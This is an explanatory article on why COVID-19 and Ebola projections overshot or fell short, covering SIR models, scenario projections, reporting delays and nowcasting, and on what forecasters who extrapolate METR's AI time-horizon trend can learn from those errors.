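# Why epidemic forecasts overshot and what AI trend forecasters should learn

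## How epidemic and AI trends are projected

Epidemic forecasters estimate how many people an infectious disease will infect, send to hospital or kill over the coming weeks or months. AI trend forecasters use similar arithmetic to project what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, or how many people will use them, from past records. Both usually start from a short series of fast-rising numbers, and the hard part is judging how long the rise will last. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some prominent projections ran far above the numbers that followed (an overshoot) and others far below them (an undershoot). Epidemiologists have since worked out many of the reasons, so AI forecasters can check for the same errors where the causes carry over.

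A forecast is a statement of what someone expects to happen, with probabilities, and anyone can score it against the outcome. A scenario projection is a calculation of what would happen under stated conditions, such as nobody changing their behaviour. A projection of deaths under unchanged behaviour can be a correct calculation and still be far from the eventual count, because people did change their behaviour.

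### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its increase in each period is proportional to its size. An outbreak of 100 infections that doubles every three days will double ten times in thirty days, reaching 102,400. The growth rate r is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the doubling time, here 0.693 / 3 = 0.231 per day, or a daily rise of about 26%. On a logarithmic axis, where each step up multiplies the quantity by the same amount, exponential growth is a straight line with slope r, so forecasters often take the logarithm of their data and extend a straight line through it.

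If the true doubling time was four days, thirty days contain only seven and a half doublings, and the outbreak reaches about 18,100. The one-day error in the doubling time therefore inflates the month-ahead forecast more than fivefold, but the week-ahead forecast only by half.

### Why epidemics slow down: the SIR model

No outbreak doubles forever, because infections use up the people who can still catch the disease. The simplest model of this is a compartmental model, meaning a set of equations that move people between states. Sudhakar, Bhansali and colleagues (2024), in *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*, set out the classic version, SIR, in which S, I and R are the fractions of a closed population that are susceptible, infectious and recovered:

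- dS/dt = −βIS. Susceptible people leave their compartment as they become infected.
- dI/dt = βIS − γI. The infectious compartment gains the newly infected and loses those who recover.
- dR/dt = γI. Recovered people accumulate and stay immune.

The transmission rate β combines how often people meet with how easily the disease passes between them. The recovery rate γ is one divided by the average infectious period, so a five-day period gives γ = 0.2 per day. The equations include the product IS because an infection requires contact between an infectious person and a susceptible one, and the model assumes that everybody mixes at random.

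The second equation rearranges to dI/dt = (βS − γ)I, where βS − γ is the growth rate. At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so S is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at rate β − γ. As S falls, the growth rate drops to zero and then turns negative.

Epidemiologists usually express this with reproduction numbers. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible and nobody has changed their behaviour. In the SIR model, a case infects β people a day for 1/γ days, so R0 = β/γ. The effective reproduction number, Re, is the same average at a given moment, after accounting for immunity and changed behaviour. The simple SIR model includes only immunity, so Re = R0 × S, where S is the fraction of people still susceptible. Cases rise while Re is above 1 and fall while it is below 1.

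For the outbreak that doubles every three days, a five-day infectious period implies β = 0.431 and R0 = 2.16. The equations then give:

| Share still susceptible | Re | Infections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 2.16 | double every 3.0 days |
| 90% | 1.94 | double every 3.7 days |
| 75% | 1.62 | double every 5.6 days |
| 60% | 1.29 | double every 12 days |
| 46% | 1.00 | peak |
| 40% | 0.86 | halve every 25 days |

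The slowdown comes late. When a tenth of the population has been infected, the doubling time has lengthened by less than a day, which would be hard to spot in noisy case counts. Infections continue after the peak, and in this model about 83% of the population is eventually infected.

Modellers add compartments as they need them. SEIR adds a class of exposed people, who carry the infection but cannot yet pass it on, and SEIRD also adds the dead. If people spend three days in the exposed class, the same three-day doubling time implies an R0 of about 3.6, and growth stops only when 73% of the population has caught the disease, compared with 54% without the exposed class. Early case counts fit both versions equally well, so modellers have to learn the length of each stage another way, for example by following individual patients.

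### Mechanistic models and curve fits

SIR and related models are mechanistic, which means they represent the process that produces the numbers, in this case transmission. A forecaster can instead fit a curve without modeling that process, by choosing a mathematical shape, adjusting it to fit the data as closely as possible, and extending it.

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington used curve fitting in its first COVID-19 model, which covered 25 March to 29 April 2020. According to Sudhakar and colleagues, the team objected to the random mixing in SEIR models, which had led to early predictions of millions of American deaths. It fitted curves to reported death rates instead, because it considered death reports more reliable than case reports while tests were scarce. Its next model was a hybrid that estimated death rates and then fitted an SEIR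 model.

A curve fit forecasts well only if the assumed shape is right, and its error bars can be misleading even when the shape is reasonable. IHME fitted a curve to cumulative deaths. Each day's total includes the previous day's, so the errors were correlated. The method assumed they were independent and therefore understated the uncertainty.

A mechanistic model can also overshoot if it leaves out an important part of the mechanism. The University of Texas COVID-19 Modeling Consortium corrected that statistical fault and fed mobile-phone data on social distancing into its model for the Austin area. Sudhakar and colleagues compared the model's forecasts from 246 dates with what happened up to 20 days later. The median forecast of the number of hospital patients was too high, and the overshoot was larger while hospitalisations were rising.

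### How METR computes a time horizon

The AI trend that gets the most attention comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the task.

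The calculation starts with how long people take to complete tasks. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software. They range from picking out which of four files is a shell script, which takes seconds, to speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, which takes eight hours. Professionals with about five years' experience made timed attempts at most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes at one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. The researchers estimated the length of the 21 tasks that had no human timing.

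Next, each AI model attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. For each model the researchers then fit a logistic curve of success against task length, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, h is the time horizon and k sets how steeply success drops as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. A model with a two-hour horizon and k = 0.86 would succeed 80% of the time on 24-minute tasks and 20% of the time on ten-hour tasks. That steepness is typical: Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

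In the last step, the researchers fit a straight line by regressing the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon on its release date, and the slope gives a doubling time. From GPT-2 in 2019, with a horizon of two seconds, to o3 in 2025, with a horizon of 110 minutes, the horizon doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). As Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, release dates play no part in estimating the horizons themselves. The method therefore did not force the straight line that METR found in the data. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

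The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people, and AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An AI with that horizon can also have a chance of success that is far from even on a particular two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

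The slope of the trend line is more reliable than its level. An unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon together, which lifts the line without changing its slope, and Kwa and colleagues say they trust the trend more than any single model's horizon for this reason. A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, supports this. Allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

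The slope can still change when the tasks change. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (METR, 2026). Over two years, the horizon grows about 21-fold at the older rate and about 48-fold at the newer one. As in outbreak forecasts, a modest difference in slope produces a large difference in the projection.

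AI forecasters also have a measurement problem that epidemiologists mostly don't, since 200 infections are twice as many as 100. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no such scale, because no available measure guarantees that one more unit always means the same amount of improvement. Nguyen and Fithian found an example in METR's own data. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, tasks hardly get harder for AI systems as they get longer, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Exponential growth in the time horizon therefore doesn't show, without further argument, how fast capability in general is growing.

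METR's trend is what epidemiologists would call a curve fit. Its regression uses only the date as an input. It leaves out computing power, researchers, and any quantity that could run out as an epidemic runs out of susceptible people, so it cannot predict a slowdown. Other curves can also fit the same data. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve, which levels off, to METR's data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* and concluded that the data alone could not rule out either an exponential or an S-curve.

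Some models of AI progress are mechanistic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", the gains from better algorithms. Finding those multipliers takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two inputs matter about equally, finding multipliers two to three times as fast requires a four- to ninefold speed-up in labour. AI systems now supply part of that labour, so progress in this model can speed up further progress, whereas in the SIR model infection eventually limits its own spread. The model's weak point is that Cotra has to assume how much each input matters, while epidemiologists can measure some of their parameters, such as the infectious period.

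### Capability curves and deployment curves

A capability curve tracks the abilities of the best AI models over time. Examples are the time horizon and Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. A deployment curve tracks how many people or firms use AI, how much they use it, or what they pay for it.

According to METR, an AI with an eight-hour time horizon cannot necessarily do a day's work, so the horizon alone is not enough to predict that employers will use it for one. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people who are new to the project, and an experienced employee would often be much quicker. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can grade.

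The gap may be large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, horizons inferred from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported for its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because they are one commentator's reconstruction and the benchmark horizons are estimates rather than METR measurements. Even a perfect measure of performance on real work would not show who will buy the system or how soon.

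Deployment and capability curves also have different limits. The share of firms using AI cannot pass 100%, and each firm that adopts it leaves one fewer to adopt, much as infections use up susceptible people. A time horizon measured in hours has no ceiling by definition. An epidemic lesson may therefore hold for deployment but fail for capability, so it needs to be tested on each separately.

### The transfer test

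Each cause of error in epidemic forecasting faces the same three questions.

1. Does AI have the same causal structure? Growth in the SIR model slows because a finite pool empties. A capability forecaster who wants to borrow that slowdown has to name the pool. If there isn't one, the resemblance between the two curves is no evidence that the AI curve will bend.

2. Does the error push the same way? Feedback operates in both fields, but frightened people slow an epidemic, while AI systems that help with research speed AI up. A forecaster who ignores the feedback will tend to overshoot in the first case and undershoot in the second. The habit of looking for feedback transfers, and the direction of the correction does not.

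3. Can the forecaster observe it in time? A cause that shows up in current data can shift the central forecast. One that becomes visible only afterwards mostly justifies a wider range.

Epidemiologists often lacked data on what was driving an epidemic, even when they had identified the cause correctly. Rosenfeld and Tibshirani, who led a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *Epidemic tracking and forecasting* (2021) that nearly ten years of US government forecasting exercises had concentrated on the pathogen and treated changes in human behaviour as secondary at most. Many of the behaviours that mattered, such as compliance with policies, did not appear in any public data stream, and the best available evidence on them was limited to surveys and mobility reports. AI forecasters similarly lack data on what happens inside AI companies. METR investigated how much AI was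 speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to Cotra, the public version of METR's report left out most of the evidence that its investigators had found most informative.

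## Which epidemic forecasts overshot, and which fell short

Researchers seldom check the forecasts they made during an outbreak, according to *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*. Most people remember a few large numbers from the news, and some of the largest were scenario projections rather than forecasts.

### Report 9

The best-known of these projections is Imperial College London's *Report 9*, published on 16 March 2020. Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) simulated COVID-19 spreading between individual people in Great Britain and the United States, in households, schools, workplaces and the wider community. They assumed an R0 of 2.4 and a death rate of 0.9% among the infected. In the simulation with no response at all, 81% of each population caught the virus, and about 510,000 people died in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the US. A rough check gives a similar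 British figure, since 81% of 65 million people is about 53 million infections, and 0.9% of those is about 470,000 deaths.

Ferguson and colleagues called the absence of any response unlikely, and thought people would very probably change their behaviour even without government orders. But they also wrote that they "would predict" these death tolls, which most readers would take as a forecast. Healthcare Purchasing News, a trade publication, ran the headline *COVID-19 predicted to infect 81% of U.S. population* and mentioned only in the body of the story that the figure assumed an unmitigated epidemic.

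Most of the report concerned what governments could do. For Great Britain, with the same R0 of 2.4, the scenarios came out as follows:

| Response | Deaths |
| --- | --- |
| None | 510,000 |
| Mitigation: isolating cases, quarantining their households and distancing the over-70s, for three to four months | about 250,000 |
| Suppression: isolating cases, quarantining their households and distancing everyone | 85,000 to 98,000 |
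| Suppression with schools and universities closed as well | 8,700 to 39,000 |

The suppression totals cover two years, with distancing and closures switched on and off according to the number of new intensive-care cases. The totals are ranges because they depend on how early the government acts. For the US, Ferguson and colleagues estimated 1.1 to 1.2 million deaths under the best mitigation policy. They concluded that mitigation would still need at least eight times the available surge capacity in hospitals, and recommended suppression.

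A single report contained British death tolls that differed almost sixtyfold, but it gave no probabilities for them, so a reader who wanted a forecast had to supply their own. Suppose someone in March 2020 had put 5% on no response (510,000 deaths), 25% on mitigation (250,000) and 70% on some form of suppression (50,000). The expected toll would have been 123,000. These weights are invented, but they show that a sensible forecast could get only a small part of its total, here about a fifth, from the famous figure of 510,000.

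Neither country followed any one scenario, so we can't tell from the outcomes whether the model was right. The UK's official count passed 150,000 deaths in January 2022, more than in any of the report's suppression scenarios and fewer than under mitigation. In the US, COVID-19 had directly caused more than one million deaths by 2022, according to CDC figures in *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*. That is close to the mitigation figure, but mostly by luck, since the simulation included neither vaccines nor new variants. The US toll does make it hard to dismiss the projection of 2.2 million deaths as absurd, because about half that many people died despite distancing and, from the end of 2020, vaccination.

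### The 2014 Ebola projection

Six years earlier, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had published a projection that was even larger relative to the outcome. In September 2014 Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, fitted a spreadsheet model to the cases that Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported up to late August. Combined cases were doubling about every 20 days. If that continued, there would be about 8,000 cases by 30 September and, after roughly six more doublings, 550,000 by 20 January 2015.

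Meltzer and colleagues also suspected that officials were missing many cases. They compared the number of treatment beds their model implied with experts' estimates of the beds in use, and derived a correction factor of 2.5. Multiplying their projected case count by this factor gave the 1.4 million cases that made the headlines.

The whole epidemic, including Guinea and everything after January, ended with 28,610 reported cases and 11,308 deaths, according to *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017). Because this tally counts only reported cases, the fair comparison is with the projection of 550,000, which was not corrected for underreporting and was at least 19 times too high. People often compare the tally with the corrected projection of 1.4 million instead, which makes the overshoot look nearly fiftyfold.

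Like Report 9, the projection was conditional. CDC's *Questions and Answers* on the estimates stated that they assumed no additional interventions and no changes in community behaviour. The same publication contained a scenario in which about 70% of patients were in treatment units or otherwise safely isolated by late December and the epidemic had almost ended by 20 January. International Business Times' *Ebola Virus Outbreak 2014* (2014) reported that CDC's director, Thomas Frieden, was optimistic that the worst case would not come true, although its headline presented 1.4 million cases as CDC's prediction. When CDC replaced the estimates in January 2015, its *Questions and Answers* (2015) listed what had changed since August: new treatment units, home care kits, community education and different behaviour.

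The condition explains much of the miss, but probably not all of it. *Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity* lists other projections from the same months, including some that allowed for a slowdown. One group projected 170,000 cases in a single Liberian county at worst, and 40,000 at best with much stronger control measures. That best case for one county exceeds the reported total for all of West Africa, and underreporting could explain only part of the gap. Another group let the reproduction number decline over time and still found that the epidemic could pass 140,000 cases. Chowell and colleagues drew on Chretien, Riley and George's 2015 review of 66 modelling studies, *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, and concluded that most models had overestimated both the peak and the final size, partly because they left out people's reactions and the clustering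 of infections within families.

The CDC model did well over short periods. Meltzer and colleagues compared its projections with case reports that arrived after they had fitted it. For Liberia, it projected 2,618 cases 11 days ahead, 9% more than the 2,407 reported. For Sierra Leone, it projected 1,505 cases 16 days ahead, 7% fewer than the 1,620 reported. Both periods were shorter than the time cases took to double. Meltzer and colleagues warned that projections of three months or less might be more appropriate, because people could change how they cared for the sick or buried the dead, but they still published the five-month figure. Chowell and colleagues would go further and treat any projection made early in an outbreak as a scenario if it extends beyond a few weeks.

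### Forecasts that someone scored

Studies that collect all of a model's predictions as originally issued and compare them with the outcome give a fairer picture of forecasters' accuracy. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (Friedman, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 386 models but included only the seven that predicted deaths at least four weeks ahead in five or more countries and had a public archive of dated forecasts.

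Friedman and colleagues used two main measures. The median absolute percent error measures the size of a typical miss, regardless of direction. The median percent error keeps the sign, so it shows whether a model tended to overestimate or underestimate deaths. For forecasts issued in October 2020, the typical miss in cumulative deaths rose from 1.0% at one week to 26.9% at twelve weeks. At six weeks, it was below 15% for every model. Three of the models typically underestimated deaths by 9% to 10% at six weeks, and the others had little bias.

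Earlier forecasts were worse, and several models had drastically overestimated deaths, especially in Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Friedman and colleagues single out Imperial's model as tending to overestimate substantially, even within the first four weeks. This model was later than the one in Report 9, and the team regularly updated it with Google data on people's movements. Its baseline assumed that movement and restrictions would stay at current levels. Friedman and colleagues scored each team's baseline as its best estimate, although Imperial's was strictly a scenario. Such a baseline will tend to overshoot if a government tightens its rules as deaths rise.

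Measuring error on cumulative deaths makes all the models look more accurate than they might on new deaths alone. Suppose a country has had 100,000 deaths, a model predicts 10,000 more in the next six weeks, and 20,000 people die. The model has missed half the new deaths, but its predicted total of 110,000 is only 8% below the actual 120,000. By October 2020, many countries' totals included months of past deaths, which diluted the errors in this way.

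The largest errors that autumn came from forecasts that fell short. Many modellers had not allowed for winter, and predicted flat or falling deaths for months when the northern hemisphere had a huge surge. In Eastern Europe and Central Asia, the typical error six weeks ahead was 29.8%. Models also tended to put the peak in daily deaths about a week too early, and forecasts made eight weeks ahead typically missed its date by 29 days.

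Friedman and colleagues mostly worked at IHME, whose own model was one of the two most accurate at twelve weeks, but they published their code and data, so others can check the result. The ranking covers only a later version of IHME's model. Its first curve fits overshot New York's need for intensive-care beds and then undershot it. A more serious limit is that the comparison excluded 379 of the 386 models, many of them because their teams kept no public archive, so nobody can say whether the excluded models were better or worse.

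The evaluation of the University of Texas model by Sudhakar and colleagues covers one metropolitan area in much more detail. They called a day "rising" if the average daily change over the previous 14 days was positive, and "falling" otherwise. They then regressed the forecast error on that label. The results for Austin give the average overshoot:

| Forecast | Falling | Rising |
| --- | --- | --- |
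| Hospital patients, 1 day ahead | 20 | 29 |
| Hospital patients, 20 days ahead | 43 | 169 |
| Intensive-care patients, 20 days ahead | 15 | 74 |
| Daily deaths, 20 days ahead | 1.7 | 4.0 |

Forecasters can use this because they know whether the count has been rising when they issue a forecast. A team that had tracked its own errors could have lowered its 20-day forecasts during surges. The correction would have been rough, because whether the count was rising explains only 12% of the variation in the 20-day hospital errors. Sudhakar and colleagues also measured errors in numbers of patients rather than percentages, so some of the difference may reflect larger counts during surges. Their regression treats the errors as independent, but forecasts issued a few days apart cover mostly the same days, so the result is less statistically significant than it looks.

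Sudhakar and colleagues extend their conclusions to every compartmental model built from differential equations. Friedman and colleagues' results don't support that, because two of the three models that ran low in October 2020 were variants of SEIR. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* found that forecasters generally did worst when cases were changing fast, whether up or down. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two-thirds of the case models did no better than assuming no change, though that doesn't mean they overshot.

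### The dispute over whether forecasting had failed

The most prominent case against the modellers appeared while the first wave was receding. Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, argued that epidemic forecasters had a poor record long before COVID-19, and that governments had locked down whole populations on the strength of their errors. Their examples included these:

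| Projection | Projected | Recorded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital beds needed in New York, spring 2020 | up to 140,000 | 18,569 patients on 10 April |
| Intensive-care beds needed in New York | up to 40,000 | 4,908 patients on 10 April |
| Deaths in Georgia in the month after reopening | over 23,000 | 896 |
| US deaths per day on 1 June 2020 | about 3,000 | 731 |
| US deaths by 30 June 2020 if states reopened | 350,000 | 122,700 |
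| UK deaths from swine flu, 2009 | 3,100 to 65,000 | 457 |

The reopening projections are the most damaging, because the usual defence, that the assumed conditions never occurred, doesn't apply to them. Modellers at Massachusetts General Hospital projected over 23,000 deaths in Georgia even if the state lifted its restrictions gradually. Georgia did lift them, so the condition roughly held, but the projection was still about 26 times too high.

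The 350,000 forecast came from the Penn Wharton Budget Model. It included 233,000 deaths attributed to reopening, which leaves 117,000 without it. The actual total of 122,700 was within 5% of that lower figure, even though many states did reopen. The baseline was therefore good, but the estimated effect of reopening was far off. Friedman and colleagues note that when a government uses scenarios to compare policies, an error in the difference between scenarios matters more than an error in the baseline. It is also much harder to check, since only one of the scenarios ever happens.

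Ioannidis and colleagues also found failures in short-range forecasts. Four models that worked directly from the data predicted the next day's deaths in each US state. For most states, the predictions came within 10% of the actual count less than a fifth of the time. Erratic reporting explains some of these misses, but they suggest that long horizons were not the only cause of the early errors.

The examples Ioannidis and colleagues collected are a poor guide to how often forecasters overshoot. They took many of them from news coverage of influential projections, and they suggest that extreme forecasts may be more likely to reach the public. They also judged some forecasts too early. Their table of failures included a June 2020 warning by Ashish Jha, director of the Harvard Global Health Institute, that the US would pass 200,000 COVID-19 deaths sometime in September. They objected that daily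 deaths had since fallen below the rate Jha assumed. Daily deaths then rose again, and the Johns Hopkins count passed 200,000 that September.

The forecast by John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist and critic of the modellers, fell well short. In April 2020 he told the journalist Fareed Zakaria that COVID-19 would probably cause fewer than 40,000 US deaths that season. By the end of June there had been three times as many. Penn Wharton's reopening figure for the same date was too high by almost the same factor. Critics also accused Ioannidis of predicting in March that there would be only 10,000 deaths. Ioannidis and colleagues reply that this was one of two extreme scenarios, the other being 40 million deaths, and that he gave both to show how little anyone knew. Readers had also mistaken the modellers' scenarios for forecasts.

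Ioannidis and colleagues included a frank account of the 40,000 figure in their paper. Ioannidis wrote that he had behaved "like an expert (i.e. a fool)" when he endorsed a single number for a journalist who wanted certainty. The account also lists specific oversights: a broadened definition of a COVID-19 death, delays in reporting deaths at weekends, and outbreaks in nursing homes with little available data. The last two are problems with observing the current state of the epidemic rather than projecting its future.

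Nassim Taleb, who writes about risk and extreme events, thought that both sides had misunderstood the problem. In the passage quoted in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), he objects to any single-number forecast. Epidemic deaths are fat-tailed, meaning that a few enormous events account for much of the total. A single number is therefore a poor guide to the risk, and Taleb wants governments to prepare for the extremes instead. According to the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), Ioannidis regards forecasts as necessary but unreliable, while Taleb rejects basing decisions on single-number forecasts.

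Ioannidis and colleagues replied that serious modellers already work with whole probability distributions, and that preparing for the worst also does harm. For example, hospitals that cleared their wards for patients who never came had delayed cancer treatment. Ioannidis and colleagues also criticized Taleb's evidence, a list of 72 major epidemics, because historians record the catastrophes and forget the many outbreaks that killed a few people. It is a good objection, and it applies equally to a table of newsworthy forecasting failures.

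The modellers replied, more simply, that their highest projections were for what would happen without interventions. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* makes this argument but concedes that modellers could say outright that the worst case will never occur in practice. Imperial's researchers went further and subtracted the deaths recorded in European countries from the deaths their model projected without interventions. They concluded that the interventions had prevented about 3.1 million deaths, as the university announced in *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths*.

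That subtraction can't show that the model was right, because any overshoot in the no-intervention figure also inflates the number of lives saved. Sweden never had a full lockdown, but the same analysis estimated that its interventions had about as large an overall effect as other countries'. Sudhakar and colleagues cite a reanalysis by Lemoine, who traced this to a separate adjustment for Sweden that was almost as large as the effect of a full lockdown elsewhere. Ioannidis and colleagues are right that modellers can excuse almost any overshoot by crediting the response. But the response may still have had an effect, and death counts alone can't show how much of the gap between forecast and outcome came from the response and how much from errors in the model.

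### Two lessons from the same pandemic

Many people concluded that modellers had raised false alarms, but some AI researchers drew nearly the opposite lesson. On 27 September 2025, Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, published an essay disputing claims that AI progress was stalling. According to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, he compared talk of an AI bubble with early reactions to COVID-19. In this account, most politicians and journalists failed to take the pandemic seriously long after exponential trends had made its timing and scale obvious. Marc Warner, chief executive of the AI company Faculty, draws the same parallel in *Like Covid, we ignore AI exponentials at our peril*, using METR's time horizons as his example of an exponential trend in AI.

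When Ferguson and colleagues published Report 9 in mid-March, the world had confirmed 6,470 deaths from COVID-19. By 18 June, the count was about 450,000. Anyone who had judged the threat by the mid-March count was therefore too low by a factor of about 70 within about three months.

But extrapolating the exponential would have produced a much larger error. If deaths had doubled every five days over the same 94 days, they would have reached nearly 3 billion. Five days is a cautious choice, since officials in New York put the doubling time for infections at nearly three. At least one prominent expert did extrapolate in public. On 27 March 2020 Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and health policy scholar, said that US cases were doubling every four days and would reach 100 million in four weeks. Two months later the country was reporting about 21,000 new cases a day. In early March the trend showed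 that something very large was coming within weeks, but not how large, so Schrittwieser's argument is better supported on timing than on scale.

The two lessons can both be true because they concern different people at different times. Schrittwieser and Warner are writing about commentators in the first weeks of 2020, who wrongly assumed that a small number would stay small, and most of whom made no forecast that anyone could score. The complaint about crying wolf concerns modellers from mid-March onwards, who were forecasting months ahead or predicting the effects of reopening, just as people had begun to react. That complaint leaves out the winter of 2020, when many models' forecasts were too low, and Ioannidis's figure of 40,000.

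The lesson to trust exponentials also has a selection problem, because it comes from an outbreak that did become a catastrophe. Someone who had learned it before 2014 would have expected hundreds of thousands of Ebola cases. Chowell and colleagues found that Google searches for "Exponential Ebola" surged between week 30 of that year and week 40, when the epidemic peaked.

This record doesn't show whether AI forecasters should adjust their projections up or down. It is more useful to compare forecasts by how many doublings they span. The CDC's Ebola model was accurate to within 10% over less than one doubling, but at least 19 times too high after about seven. At the 131-day doubling time that METR estimated in January 2026, a four-month extrapolation of AI time horizons covers about one doubling, and a two-year extrapolation covers between five and six. Even if AI progress doesn't slow, an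 estimated doubling time that is 10% too short would inflate the four-month figure by about 7% and the two-year figure by nearly half. An error of that size in the doubling time would explain only a small part of the Ebola model's overshoot, most of which occurred because growth slowed after the modellers had measured it.

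## Checking dates, counts and measurements

Extending a trend requires measuring its slope, and recorded numbers can have a different slope from the thing they record. Reports arrive late, laboratories test more people than they did the month before, and health departments change what they count as a case. Any of these can make an epidemic appear to speed up or slow down while the virus spreads at the same rate. Data on AI trends have some of the same faults.

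### Which date a case carries

An infection produces several dates. Someone might catch the virus on the 1st of the month, develop a cough on the 6th, take a test on the 8th and appear in the official figures on the 12th. If they die, they might die on the 22nd, and the death might take another week to be counted. Rosenfeld and Tibshirani found that the websites of American health departments variously dated COVID-19 cases by when the test was done, when the specimen was collected, when the health authority received the case, or when the website published it. The date of first symptoms is the most informative, but departments often didn't have it.

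A constant delay doesn't distort a trend's growth rate, but it can make the level badly out of date. Suppose infections double every three days and deaths follow three weeks later. Deaths then double every three days too, but infections have doubled seven times since the people now dying caught the virus, so there are 128 times as many today.

A changing delay distorts the trend. If the delay lengthens by L′ days per day, cases plotted by report date grow at r(1 − L′), where r is the true growth rate. For example, a laboratory backlog that adds one day to the delay every five days gives L′ = 0.2, and infections that double every 6 days appear to double every 7.5. While the laboratory catches up, the delay shrinks and growth looks faster than it is.

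Rosenfeld and Tibshirani report that during COVID-19, audits, corrections and cleared backlogs frequently caused huge artificial spikes and drops in the data. Data aggregators such as Johns Hopkins University tried to spread these back over the right days with help from local officials. Public Health England left 15,841 positive tests out of its daily totals between 25 September and 2 October 2020 because a spreadsheet file ran out of rows. It added them that weekend, so anyone fitting a line to reported cases saw growth that was too slow for a week and then far too fast.

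### Right truncation and nowcasting

Plotting cases by test date assigns backlogged cases to the correct days, but counts for the most recent days are incomplete because some reports haven't arrived yet. Statisticians call this right truncation.

Suppose 30% of positive tests reach the database on the day of the test, 60% within one day, 80% within two, 90% within three and all within four. The table shows what a forecaster would see today in two epidemics, one with a steady 1,000 cases a day and the other with cases doubling every six days.

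| Day of test | Reports in so far | Steady epidemic: recorded | Growing epidemic: true cases | Growing epidemic: recorded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four days ago | 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Three days ago | 90% | 900 | 1,122 | 1,010 |
| Two days ago | 80% | 800 | 1,260 | 1,008 |
| Yesterday | 60% | 600 | 1,414 | 849 |
| Today | 30% | 300 | 1,587 | 476 |

The steady epidemic appears to be halving every 2.3 days. The growing one looks flat and then seems to collapse. This apparent drop recurs every day. By tomorrow, today's count of 300 will have risen to 600, and the chart will end with a new count of 300.

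Nowcasting means estimating events that have already happened but haven't yet reached the data. In its simplest form, the forecaster divides each day's count by the share of reports that has usually arrived by then. Today's 300 divided by 0.3 gives 1,000, which removes the false decline. The method depends on reporting delays staying the same. If a holiday closes some offices and only 20% of today's reports arrive, the count is 200 and the nowcast is 200 / 0.3 = 667, which is a third too low. The newest day needs the largest correction, so its estimate is the least certain, which makes it hard to spot a peak.

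During COVID-19, daily counts built from medical insurance claims could keep changing for up to 60 days, because doctors often file claims weeks or months after seeing the patient. For many of these COVID-related series, Rosenfeld and Tibshirani report that the first published value differed from the final one by a median of over 10%. The values typically took about 30 days to come within 5% of the final figure. These revisions followed a regular pattern, so a statistician with enough old versions of the data could learn to predict them. Revisions to public health reports were much less regular.

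Old versions of the data matter because a nowcaster needs to know what the figures were at the time. American agencies traditionally held back provisional data until they stabilized. The National Center for Health Statistics published a jurisdiction's percentage of deaths from pneumonia, influenza and COVID-19 only after receiving records of at least 20% of the deaths it expected. Rosenfeld and Tibshirani point out that even very incomplete figures can help a modeller who has a record of how earlier figures were revised.

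### The ascertainment rule

Some infections never reach the data at all. Let I(t) be the true number of new infections on day t, and a(t) the ascertainment, meaning the share of them that the data record. Recorded cases are then

C(t) = a(t) × I(t)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, ln C = ln a + ln I. The slope of a quantity's logarithm is its growth rate, so

growth rate of recorded cases = growth rate of infections + growth rate of ascertainment

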